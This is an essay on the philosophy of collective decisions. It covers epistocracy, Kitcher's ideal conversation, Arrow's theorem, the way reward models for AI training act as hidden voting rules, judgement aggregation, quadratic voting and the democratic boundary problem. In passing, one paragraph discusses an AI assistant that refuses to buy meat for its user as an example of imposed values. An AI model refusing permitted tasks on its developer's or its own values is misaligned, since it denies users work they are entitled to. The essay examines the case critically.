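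Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, argues that we can recognise progress without assuming our preferred conclusion, by examining the process that led to a change. She gives two processes that give us reason to trust the result: reducing bias and conducting "experiments in living". She compares reducing bias to blinding in a drug trial, which makes the result more reliable but doesn't guarantee it. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States conducted experiments in living when they tried free labour after slavery, and freed people fought over its terms. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, concludes that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them based on moral argument alone.

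The escapes are excellent evidence against the claim that slaves were content. It is harder to infer that slavery was wrong from the fact that slaves rejected it, because slaveholders rejected abolition just as firmly. Anderson can discount the slaveholders' refusal because they had the power to ignore criticism, and an observer can establish that they had this power without first deciding who was right. This seems to me a good but incomplete reply, because people without power make mistakes too. Working-class protesters in Victorian England fought compulsory smallpox vaccination, and many of them had the medical facts wrong. Contention is therefore evidence, sometimes very strong, that a rule needs another look.

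Experiments in living also work best when a society can reverse them. A legislature can repeal a bad labour law, but it can't remove an edited gene from the people who have inherited it.

### Kitcher's ideal conversation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a discussion about which research a society should pursue. He calls science "well-ordered" when its choice of problems would win the approval of "an ideal conversation, embodying all human points of view, under conditions of mutual engagement" (*Science in a Democratic Society*, quoted by Jung, Kaiser and Seide). The participants represent everyone affected, in every country, including people not yet born. They learn from scientists what each line of research might achieve, and they learn how the results would affect others. They revise their own preferences and try to advance the wishes that the others eventually form. They also aim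 for consensus, according to *Science's Social Responsibility* in Issues in Science and Technology. They end with a list of projects and the support each should receive.

Kitcher wants institutions that reach roughly the same results as this conversation would, without anyone staging it. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, quotes him as saying that "any actual conversation of this type is impossible" and that a population-wide imitation would probably be a very bad idea, since real people deliberate imperfectly and at some cost.

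Larroulet Philippi objects that we can't know what those results would be. He compares the task with John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Rawls gave his imaginary choosers a short list of options and made them all want the same basic goods, yet philosophers still dispute what they would choose. Kitcher's participants differ in all the ways real people do, and they have to compare all possible research, from cosmology to education.

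Kitcher does predict that the participants would choose the *fair-share principle*, under which research on each disease is in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how tractable the disease is. Suppose a fund has $100 million for two diseases. Disease A causes 90 per cent of the suffering and disease B causes 10 per cent, but B's few patients are the worst off. Fair shares would give B $10 million. Larroulet Philippi notes that the participants could just as plausibly choose equal effort, which would give B $50 million, or some priority for the worst off, which would give it more than $10 million. We can't tell from the description of the conversation which they would pick. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that we have no reason to adopt the ideal.

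I think the objection succeeds against any detailed research agenda, but the ideal still has some use. Larroulet Philippi himself cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that we can recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection looks like. Kitcher applied the fair-share principle to the "10/90 gap", medical research's disproportionate focus on treatments for well-off patients. The principles of equal effort and priority for the worst off would probably also move money towards the diseases of the poor, so people who would never agree on the ideal budget could agree on that change.

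A real forum can also copy some features of the conversation. Durán and Pirtle (2020), in *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment*, used Kitcher's ideal to ask how much participants need to know. They examined citizen forums on NASA's 2014 Asteroid Initiative, where members of the public debated ways to explore Mars, and coded passages by how much information people seemed to need before they felt comfortable taking a position. They recommend teaching participants why a scientific question came to matter and what other people value, and they think the organisers should have given more of this background on Mars. They would also let citizens judge when they know enough to contribute. Leaving this judgement to citizens is reasonable for questions of value but risky for questions of fact, because people can feel ready when they are badly misinformed.

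Copying one feature of ideal deliberation doesn't necessarily bring a forum closer to the ideal result. Participants who learn the science but don't care about one another may pursue their own interests more skilfully. Larroulet Philippi distinguishes an "ideal-answer", which we could aim at by any means, from an "ideal-procedure", whose result we learn only by carrying it out. Kitcher meant his research agenda as an ideal answer. An actual forum more plausibly approximates an ideal procedure, because it can bring in missing perspectives, teach participants what they need to know and make them justify their proposals to one another, even if nobody knows what perfect deliberators would have said.

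### An equal say, whoever is right

On a purely procedural view, a society owes its members an equal say because they are equals, whether or not they judge well. According to Rost's summary in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Christiano requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. A woman on the losing side of a referendum on embryo editing can at least see that her vote counted as much as anyone's. She couldn't say that if a committee of bioethicists had made the same decision for her.

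Steingrüber and Baum examine a related argument, that imposing contested values on people without giving them a say is illegitimate coercion. Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its developer imposes a value on the user, but if she can easily buy the meat herself or use another assistant, this is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. The argument becomes serious when one system is the only practical way to shop. By the same reasoning, people have a stronger claim to a say in a national ban on embryo editing than in one clinic's refusal to offer it.

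But equality can't be the whole justification for voting. Tossing a coin to choose between a ban and permission would also treat everyone equally, and hardly anybody would accept it. We seem to expect a decision to respond to people's reasons as well as to be fair. The procedural view also rests on moral assumptions, such as that votes should be equal and discussion inclusive. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, because the procedure is meant to justify contested values, but some people might reasonably reject the values behind the procedure.

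### Competence and authority

Jason Brennan, a political philosopher at Georgetown University, thinks that a right to vote regardless of competence is unjust to everyone else. In *The Ethics of Voting* he argued only that uninformed and irrational voters should choose to abstain. In a later article he argued that they should not have the vote, as the economist Bryan Caplan reports in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* (Bet On It). Brennan compares an electorate to a jury. If jurors convict a defendant out of spite or without paying attention to the evidence, the state should not enforce the verdict. Voters also decide what the state will force on other people, so those people, like the defendant, have a right to competent decisions. He concludes that epistocracy would be less unjust than universal suffrage.

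David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, gives the best-known reply. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians sets out the three claims that he finds in most arguments for epistocracy:

- Some political questions have correct answers.
- Some citizens know more of those answers than others.
- Their knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts the claims about truth and knowledge but rejects the one about authority. He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) he asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" *Why Not Epistocracy?* supposes that a small group does know best what the state should do, and argues that its right to rule still doesn't obviously follow. Estlund thinks that whatever connects knowledge with authority must be acceptable to all reasonable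 citizens, and that no way of picking out the wise meets that test. If graduates or economists had extra votes, for instance, a reasonable person could suspect them of biases that outweigh what they know.

Brennan replies that he is taking power away from people who lack the competence to use it, not giving anyone authority for being an expert, much as taking a drunk driver's keys doesn't give the sober passengers authority over him. But the people who keep the vote would still rule over those who lose it, and somebody would have to write the competence test. A reasonable citizen could distrust the examiners for the same reasons Estlund gives for distrusting graduates.

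Estlund's standard may also be too demanding. Thomas Mulligan argues in *Social Theory and Practice* that it would rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement along with epistocracy. Caplan objected that majorities boss people too. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), and added that some bosses may have a satisfactory answer to his question.

Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* makes an argument that doesn't depend on universal acceptability. Obeying an expert makes sense only if it is easier to identify the expert and follow her instructions than to weigh the reasons yourself. Viehoff argues that on political questions in a diverse society, citizens either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones. For example, a Catholic and a utilitarian who wanted expert moral guidance on embryo editing would go to different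 people.

Estlund is right that knowledge doesn't by itself confer authority, though this doesn't show that majorities have authority. Brennan's case is strongest on factual questions, where a regulator can test competence. To test competence on whether parents may choose a child's traits, a regulator would have to assume an answer to the question the vote is meant to settle. Steingrüber and Baum suggest dividing the work, for example by asking the public which considerations matter and letting experts add any it missed.

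### Could an AI that knew our values choose for us?

In 2026 several papers took up a version of this dispute in which the wise ruler is a machine. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) defends human direction of science but considers a hard objection. Scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, so if an AI understood human values perfectly and could combine the public's preferences, why not let it choose?

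They accept the premise but still answer no. They would welcome AI that proposes research agendas, but they argue that values "are not fixed facts waiting to be discovered" and that communities form them by deliberating. They compare the AI's choice to an election forecast. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its forecast would not replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

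Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher for the point about deliberation, but his account of the research agenda gives it less support than they need. He judges an agenda by the outcome of a conversation that he thinks can never take place. An AI that could work out that outcome would supply what Larroulet Philippi says is missing, and anyone who thinks that values depend on *hypothetical* deliberation should welcome it. To object to the AI's choice on these grounds, Heidari and Mohseni have to hold that *actual* deliberation partly makes our values what they are.

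The election analogy doesn't depend on that claim. It works like consent in medicine, where a surgeon who knows her patient will agree to an operation still has to ask. But surgeons act on predicted consent when a patient is unconscious, so the analogy is strongest where people can answer for themselves.

Two other papers find problems with the idea of perfect knowledge. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if a system shapes people's preferences, satisfying those preferences moulds people instead of serving them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) holds that some benefits of deliberation, such as greater empathy and mutual justification, require people to take part themselves. A perfect forecast of what people would conclude would not give them those benefits.

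Rost is more concerned with power than with prediction. He applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. A benevolent superintelligent ruler would therefore still dominate citizens who had no effective way to challenge it. Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favorable to such a ruler, because its test is only whether obeying helps people do what they already have reason to do. But people would have to be able to assess the ruler's record, and Rost doubts that they could if the ruler were far more capable than they are.

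On the other side, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes AI representatives that could take part in lawmaking for people and narrow the gap between what they want and what becomes law. It predicts strong pressure to hand decisions to AI because the outcomes will be better from many perspectives, although it doesn't endorse replacing people completely. The comparison with existing politics is fair, since a family with Huntington's disease has no say in most research budgets now and would lose little if an AI's proposal replaced a committee's. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this exclusion is a reason to include more people. They admit that full deliberation takes a lot of resources and would reserve it for important decisions. For other decisions, AI could do much of the work, as long as people set the standards and keep real authority to reject its proposals.

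Whatever values are, we could confirm that an AI knew ours perfectly only by using a check that didn't rely on the AI, and the obvious check is to ask people.

### Three claims for inclusion

People who want the public to help choose a technology's purposes may be claiming that inclusion produces better answers, that it makes a decision legitimate, or that it lets a society determine its own future. These claims depend on different assumptions about values.

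The claim about *better answers* needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the actual vote. Moral facts would provide one, as would the outcome of an ideal discussion or, for a relativist, a culture's standards. A simple expressivist can make the claim only about the factual and practical parts of a decision, or about helping people make their attitudes consistent. The claim also needs evidence that including more people improves the result, which Anderson offers for abolition and Landemore for political problems more generally. If experts or an AI did better, the claim would support relying on them instead.

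*Legitimacy* requires a moral premise about power, but not a correct answer to the disputed question. The premise might be that nobody may impose rules on others without giving them an equal say. A realist can regard that premise as a fact, a constructivist as something people would agree on, and an expressivist as a commitment she is prepared to defend. A relativist has more trouble, because she can't use it against a society whose standards reject equality.

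*Self-determination* means that a community has reason to choose its own aims even if someone else would choose them equally well. This idea fits most naturally with the view that actual deliberation helps to create values. But a realist can accept it too, just as she can believe that adults have the right to choose their own careers even if they choose badly.

How a government should involve the public depends on its aim. To get better answers about embryo editing, it could consult a few hundred people whose experience differs in useful ways and ignore everyone else. For a rule to be legitimate, everyone who must live under it needs an equal say in it or a fair way to contest it. Self-determination requires the public's choice to take effect, so a panel that the government is free to ignore would not provide it, however good its advice.

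## Can conflicting values be combined into one consistent answer?

After a society asks people what they value, it still needs a rule for turning their answers into one decision. Even if each person's values are consistent, the combined result may not be.

Take a committee of three people who each rank the goods in the Collective Intelligence Project's trilemma:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
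| Ana | progress | safety | participation |
| Ben | safety | participation | progress |
| Carla | participation | progress | safety |

Ana and Carla prefer progress to safety, so progress wins that vote two to one. Ana and Ben prefer safety to participation. But Ben and Carla prefer participation to progress, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever good the committee puts first, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

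Condorcet also discovered this problem. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) explains that a cycle lets whoever sets the agenda influence the outcome. If the committee first votes between progress and safety, progress wins, then loses to participation. If it starts with safety against participation, progress wins. If it starts with participation against progress, safety wins. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore choose the winner by saving that option for the last vote.

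If three people each picked one of the six possible orders at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or 1 in 18, would produce a cycle. The chance rises with more people and more options. But real opinions aren't random, and several researchers argue that cycles are rare in practice.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of combining rankings removes the difficulty entirely. If there are at least three options and at least two people, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

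- It works for any rankings that people might hold.
- It ranks all the options for the group, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order for any two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count avoids cycles by giving points for each place in a ranking, but the group's order for two options can depend on a third. Suppose three people rank progress first, safety second and participation third, while two others rank safety first, participation second and progress third. With two points for a first place and one for a second, safety wins with 7 points, ahead of progress with 6 and participation with 2. If participation were not on the ballot, progress would beat safety by three votes to two.

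Arrow's theorem shows that every rule fails for some combination of rankings, but people may not hold those rankings. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he argued that results like Arrow's undermine the meaningfulness of democracy. But the theorem does mean that "the will of the people" can depend on the rule as well as on people's rankings.

### The voting rule inside AI training

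AI developers already use something close to a Borda count, mostly without choosing it as a voting rule. To train a language model (an AI system that produces and analyses text), they ask people called annotators which of two answers is better. They then fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, to these choices and train the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

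The usual formula predicts that an annotator will prefer answer *y* to answer *z* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))), where *r* is the score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer. The best-fitting scores then make each answer's average predicted chance of winning equal to the share of comparisons it actually wins. A higher score always means a higher predicted chance, so the scores rank the answers by average win rate, which is also their Borda order. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats this as a known result.

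The Borda count favours answers that few people strongly dislike, which can help with compromise but can also favour bland answers. Adding a near-duplicate answer can also change the winner. Suppose our five voters are annotators, and the third option is a slightly worse rewording of the safety answer. They would rank the three answers as before, so adding the rewording makes the safety answer win. Language models often produce such rewordings. Developers can give less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone has to decide when two answers count as the same.

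Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, discarding the size of the majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces a different rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. In our example, progress wins two contests and safety only one, so a step that looks like tidying the data changes the winner.

Real reward models can even fail the unanimity condition. They calculate scores from shared features of the text instead of storing a separate score for every answer, so a change that fits one comparison affects many others. Ge and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of reward models, the best overall fit can therefore give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers. Later work extended the result to richer models. The result shows that such failures are possible, but it doesn't show how common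 they are.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this implicit voting "the hidden ballot in the loss function". The loss function is the measure of error that training reduces. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues propose testing finished AI systems as if they were voting rules. One test would check whether, and how often, people who state a preference get an outcome they like less than if they had kept quiet. They have not yet run such tests.

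### The discursive dilemma

Majorities can also contradict themselves on yes-or-no questions. Suppose our committee must decide whether to release a gene drive, a genetic change built to spread through a wild population, such as mosquitoes that carry malaria. The law permits release if and only if the benefits outweigh the risks and the affected communities consent.

| | Do benefits outweigh risks? | Do communities consent? | Release? |
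|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member applies the law correctly. Yet a majority accepts each condition for releasing the gene drive, and a majority also rejects the release that follows from those conditions. The committee therefore releases the gene drive if it votes on the conditions, but not if it votes directly on release.

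This is the discursive dilemma. It matters more for a public body than for a crowd guessing the weight of an ox, because a public body has to give reasons. In this case, a committee that refuses release can't name any condition that a majority thinks the proposal fails.

Dietrich and List show that the same thing happens with numbers. In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity, employment and gross domestic product (GDP), which is productivity multiplied by employment.

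| | GDP per worker (€ thousand) | Workers (million) | GDP (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Every expert's figures multiply correctly, but the medians don't, since 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion and the median GDP is 2,900 billion. The averages don't multiply correctly either, as they would imply a GDP of 3,090 billion.

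### What Dietrich and List proved

They then proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to medians and averages. Whenever three or more issues depend on one another in this way, no rule can meet six conditions:

- It accepts any consistent judgements from the members.
- Its results are consistent.
- It treats all members equally.
- If the group splits between two complete sets of judgements, it doesn't favour either set in advance.
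- The result on each issue depends only on the members' answers to that issue.
- If one more member adopts the group's result, the result stays the same.

Dietrich and List think the last two conditions are the easiest to question. The estimate of GDP, for example, should arguably take into account what the experts think about employment. But they also prove that any rule that accepts all consistent judgements and is safe from strategic voting must satisfy both conditions. Strategic voting means misreporting a judgement to pull the group's answer towards one's real view. A group that wants consistent answers to connected questions therefore has to accept some opportunities for strategic voting or give up one of the more basic conditions.

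Larger groups won't necessarily have consistent median answers. If the jury theorem's assumptions hold, the medians approach the truth as the group grows, and true answers can't contradict one another. But Dietrich and List call those assumptions very unrealistic, and if members only tend to be competent, contradictions can persist. The theorem also applies only where there is a correct answer. If there is none about how much risk is acceptable, adding people won't make their medians consistent.

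Neither the median nor the average guarantees consistency, but the median does better overall because exaggerated answers affect it less. The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose three experts put the chance that a gene drive spreads to another species at 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 30, but the average on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, is 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 1,000 on both scales.

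Bachmann and colleagues suggest using medians to set the thresholds an AI system must meet before deployment, such as the largest acceptable bias in a program that filters job applications. They don't know of any work on choosing both the measures and the thresholds in one procedure.

### Deciding the premises first, or finding the nearest compromise

A group can restore consistency by voting only on the premises and deriving the rest from them. The economic panel would multiply the median for productivity by the median for employment, giving a GDP of 2,756 billion. Our committee would accept both conditions and release the gene drive.

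But someone has to choose the premises. If the panel treated GDP and employment as premises, it would keep the GDP estimate of 2,900 billion euros and derive productivity of about 112,000 euros per worker instead of 106,000. Dietrich and List think this choice is no problem where some variables clearly determine the others. In a complex system such as the climate or the economy, there may be no clear starting point.

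The procedure also gives members a reason to lie. Ben thinks the benefits outweigh the risks but opposes release because he thinks the communities don't consent. If he votes no on the benefits, that condition fails by two votes to one, and he gets the decision he wanted. The public record then wrongly shows that most of the committee thought the gene drive too risky.

A distance-based rule instead selects the consistent set of answers closest overall to the members' own. The distance is the number of answers on which each member differs from the proposed result, added up across members. Ana's answers differ from Ben's on two questions and from Carla's on two, so adopting hers gives a total distance of 4. Rejecting both conditions gives 5. Adopting Ben's or Carla's answers also gives 4, so the rule produces a three-way tie between the members' answers.

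We could break the tie by deciding that some questions matter more. If a disagreement about release counts double, Ana's answers get 6 points of disagreement and Ben's and Carla's get 5 each, so the committee refuses release. If disagreements about the conditions count double instead, Ana's answers get 6 and the others get 7 each, so it approves. The result is always consistent, but here it depends on the weights we choose.

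### Putting the options on one line

Majority voting can also give a consistent answer when people's opinions fall along a single scale. Suppose 100 people choose among three policies on embryo editing, which run from strict to permissive: a ban, treatment only, and enhancement as well. 40 people prefer the ban, 35 treatment only and 25 enhancement, and everyone likes the options less the further they are from their favourite. Treatment only beats the ban by 60 to 40, because those who want enhancement prefer treatment only to a ban. It also beats enhancement by 75 to 25. There is no cycle, and the winner is the median person's favourite.

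Rankings that fit a line in this way are called *single-peaked*. Ana, Ben and Carla's rankings of the three goods can't be single-peaked, because each good is someone's last choice. Whichever good we put in the middle, someone ranks it below the goods at both ends.

Dietrich and List describe a similar restriction for connected judgements. If, for any two members, one gives answers at least as high as the other's on every issue, then some member has the middle answer on every issue, and the group can adopt all of that member's answers. The gene drive committee doesn't meet this condition, because Ben is more favourable than Carla on benefits but less favourable on consent.

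A society can't require its members to have single-peaked rankings. Someone might rank "treatment only" last because she thinks that editing out only diseases singles out disabled people. A rule that works only for single-peaked rankings can't accommodate her view, which the others may need to hear.

Deliberation might bring rankings closer to a single line without excluding anyone. List and colleagues tested this with nine deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together for a weekend to talk with one another and with experts, and then survey them again. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and calculated the share of participants it fitted.

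That share rose by 10 percentage points on average. On the seven least familiar issues, it rose from about 49 per cent to about 63 per cent. On the three most familiar issues it didn't rise, perhaps because people had already discussed them for years. It rose by 15 points among people who did well on a factual quiz at the end, and by 5 points among those who did badly. This fits the idea that learning matters, although people who did well on the quiz may differ in other ways too.

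Participants' agreement about first choices rose on only 4 of the 13 issues. But List and colleagues think that people often reached "meta-agreement", a shared understanding of what they disagreed about. In a debate about energy, for example, they might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between. They could still disagree about how much to pay for clean air, but a cycle would be less likely.

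The evidence is encouraging but limited. Nine of the 13 issues came from polls about Texas electricity, and many rankings didn't fit the best line even after deliberation. If the pattern holds for new technologies, the best time to deliberate is before most people have heard much about them.

### Choosing a set of principles

Sometimes a group can choose several winners instead of one. A developer may shape a language model's behaviour with a model constitution, a written set of principles. Bachmann and colleagues suggest treating the choice of these principles as an election with several winners.

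Suppose 100 people must together choose five principles from a list. Sixty of them approve the same five principles about personal freedom, and the other 40 all approve the same five about protecting people from harm. If the most-approved principles win, the majority gets all five places. Under a proportional rule, every 20 people who agree, a fifth of the total, have a claim to one of the five places, so the majority gets three and the minority gets two. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which a group's claim depends on its size and on how many candidates (here, principles) all its members approve.

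Whoever writes the list can therefore strengthen a minority by offering one version of its concern that all its members accept, or weaken it by offering several. For example, twenty people with the same concern may have no claim to a place if they divide their approval among four versions of it.

Proportional selection can also leave conflicting principles in the constitution. For example, a constitution could include both "respect parents' choices about their children" and "oppose genetic advantages that only the rich can buy". When a user asks about paying for genetic enhancement, the model can't fully follow both. Halpern and colleagues note that someone still has to use discretion when principles conflict. A developer who does this alone can undo in practice the balance the vote achieved.

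### Counting how much people care

Arrow's theorem takes only rankings as inputs. A ranking doesn't show whether someone mildly prefers safety to progress or would give up almost anything for it. The comparisons used in AI training omit this information too. If annotators split evenly between two answers, it may be that nobody cares which one wins or that two camps care intensely. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison from each person isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but that two can be, under some assumptions about the form people's preferences take.

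*Quadratic voting* lets people show how much they care about an issue by buying more votes on it. Each person has a budget of credits, and casting *v* votes on an issue costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and four cost 16. If two people each cast four votes against releasing a gene drive and seven people each cast one vote in favour, the opponents win by eight votes to seven.

The purpose of the square is to make people cast votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose each extra vote is worth *w* credits to a person because it might change the outcome. Casting *v* votes is then worth a net *wv* − *v*² credits to her, which is greatest when *v* = *w*/2. Someone to whom a vote is worth 8 credits casts four, and someone to whom it is worth 2 casts one. In our example the opponents' stakes add up to 16 and the supporters' to 14, so the vote favours the side with more at stake.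 This assumes that everyone sees the same chance that a vote will matter, and that nobody coordinates.

Voters can gain a great deal by coordinating. A person with 16 credits can cast four votes alone, but if she spreads the credits among 16 friends or fake accounts, they can cast 16. The seven supporters could also agree to cast two votes each, using 4 credits apiece instead of 1, and they would win by 14 votes to eight. Organisers therefore need to verify people's identities and discourage pacts, which is difficult in an online vote.

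Unequal budgets are the other main problem. If people buy votes with real money, someone who can spend a hundred times as much can cast ten times as many votes. Organisers can instead give everyone the same number of artificial credits, but the votes then measure only how much each person cares about one issue compared with the others on the ballot. A villager whose life depends on four of the issues might spend 4 of her 16 credits on each, which gives her two votes per issue, while a distant campaigner who cares about only one of them would spend all 16 credits on it and cast four votes.

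Caring strongly also doesn't give someone a right to decide. If the two opponents live where the gene drive would spread, many people would think they should outweigh seven supporters who live elsewhere. The case is much weaker if the opponents are simply zealous, but quadratic voting treats both situations alike. Bachmann and colleagues accept that people whom a system affects more may deserve more weight, and they want the public to set the weights democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advice. But the council would need its own voting rule, which would raise the same problem.

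### Several answers instead of one

If no single answer is acceptable to everyone, a society can sometimes permit several. For a cycle like Ana, Ben and Carla's, the fairest rule may be a lottery that gives each good a one-in-three chance. This is a *maximal lottery*, one that no other option or mixture of options would beat on average in a majority vote. When one option beats every other head to head, that option is certain to be chosen.

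Settling questions of value by lottery makes more sense for a system that answers the same question millions of times, because a language model could vary its answers so that each view appears regularly. Halpern and colleagues describe several alternatives. A model could present different views side by side, or developers could train several models on the judgements of different groups and let users choose among them. They could also adapt one model to each user, although this might narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

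This approach would correct the bias that arises when training towards a single score makes majority views even more dominant in a model's answers than they were among the annotators. It would also spare people a fight over questions that don't need a common answer. For example, a Catholic and a utilitarian could consult different models about their own medical choices.

When there are many decisions to make, stakeholders can also take turns. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a group that makes up a given percentage of the stakeholders, after any weighting, should be able to influence at least that percentage of the decisions over time. A minority that loses one decision can then expect to win others.

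None of these methods works well for a technology that affects everyone alike. A gene drive is designed to spread, so a village that refuses it may end up with the same altered mosquitoes as a village that accepted it. A lottery would give each side a chance, but everyone would have to live with the result. Taking turns fails too, because people may be unable to remove the mosquitoes when the other side's turn comes. The committee has to give one answer for everyone, and its members can best protect themselves by agreeing on the voting rule before they know which answer it will produce.

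## Who has to be included, and what does being included require?

Agreeing on a voting rule doesn't settle who gets to vote, and a vote can't settle it either, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. Suppose a government plans to release gene drive mosquitoes near its border. People across the border want a say, because the mosquitoes will fly there too. The country's citizens could vote on whether to include their neighbours, but the neighbours would have no say in that vote. Letting both countries vote would include the neighbours before anyone had decided whether they should be included.

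Political theorists call the question of who has to be included the *boundary problem*. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) describes Frederick Whelan's view that democratic theory can't solve it, because a method for making group decisions presupposes a group. Joseph Schumpeter thought that each people must define itself, and that we may disapprove of a society that excludes people by sex, race or religion but shouldn't call it undemocratic. Robert Dahl replied that Britain would then arguably have been a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote.

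If Dahl is right that this is absurd, democracy must involve more than a procedure. Song thinks it rests on values, above all equality, and that we can work out from those values who should be included. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, likewise holds that democracy requires the right group of people as well as a democratic method.

### Everyone affected, or everyone bound?

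The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. It has a precedent in the Roman private law maxim "what touches all must be approved by all", and governments endorsed a similar principle at Copenhagen. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle anyone would find. He was reluctant to dismiss even the suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in US elections, since US policy affects them so much.

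The philosopher Robert Goodin takes the principle further in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). As Song explains his argument, we can't give the vote only to the people a decision actually affects, because we don't know who they are until the decision is made. The neighbours' lives will change if the government releases the mosquitoes but not if it drops the plan, and which it does may depend on whether they can vote. Goodin therefore includes everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any question that might come up, which gives virtually everyone in the world a vote on every decision.

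The first step of this argument is hard to fault, but its extension to every possible question is less convincing. If the only question is whether to release one kind of mosquito at one site, it might affect only people within the mosquitoes' eventual range, which could be a continent but needn't be the world. But whoever chooses the question also helps decide who votes. Miller therefore argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that we have to settle three things together: where and to whom a decision applies, who takes part in it, and which issues are on the agenda.

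*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. Goodin can reply that the principle does set a boundary, one that includes the whole world. But few people would want strangers on another continent to vote on their local bus routes, so most defenders of the principle look for a way to limit it.

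One way to include people is to give them power in proportion to their stakes. Song points out that this can be even more radical than equal votes, since a US trade decision may affect the basic interests of many Latin Americans and only minor interests of many US citizens. The political theorist Mark Warren, in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), limits claims for inclusion to cases that affect people's essential interests in developing and governing their own lives, so missing out on a new film gives nobody a claim. He also notes that people can have a say without a vote, through the right to sue, to protest or to have an advocacy group speak for them.

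Someone would have to measure the stakes, and people have a reason to exaggerate their own. In the same collection, Goodin prefers to give each person one vote in a body that handles many issues, because someone with little at stake in one decision will probably have a lot at stake in another. He admits that this may not work for a special-purpose body such as a water board. A body set up to govern a single technology has the same problem, so it has to judge whose stakes are larger.

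Instead of giving outsiders a vote, we could also protect them by forbidding any group to harm people who have no say in its decisions. A factory can comply by containing its waste, but a government can't contain a gene drive in the same way.

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say only to people who must obey a decision. Its defenders argue that coercion makes one person an instrument of another's will, and that the state owes anyone it coerces a part in making its laws. The principle explains why resident immigrants should perhaps have a vote and citizens who have moved abroad perhaps should not. It is broader than it looks, because border laws coerce foreigners who want to enter, and many states claim the right to prosecute terrorists and counterfeiters anywhere in the world. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius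 (2024) find difficulties even in the best version of the principle and would treat it as part of the all-affected principle.

The all-subjected principle also has an important gap when applied to new technologies, because a company that releases a product doesn't order anyone to do anything. If parents feel they must buy genetic enhancements because other parents have, the company's decision has changed their lives, but no law has coerced them. They have a claim to be included under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected principle. *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights* instead bases inclusion on taking part in an institution with shared goals, which would give a biotechnology company's workers a say, but not necessarily the people living downwind of its mosquitoes.

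Song would keep the electorate within the state. She argues that states secure the rights that make citizens equals, and that a shared political life makes people more willing to give way today because they expect others to do so tomorrow. She thinks a worldwide electorate would be too large and unstable to sustain this solidarity. Goodin proposes adding a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone affected across borders would have a vote, and leaving local matters to local voters.

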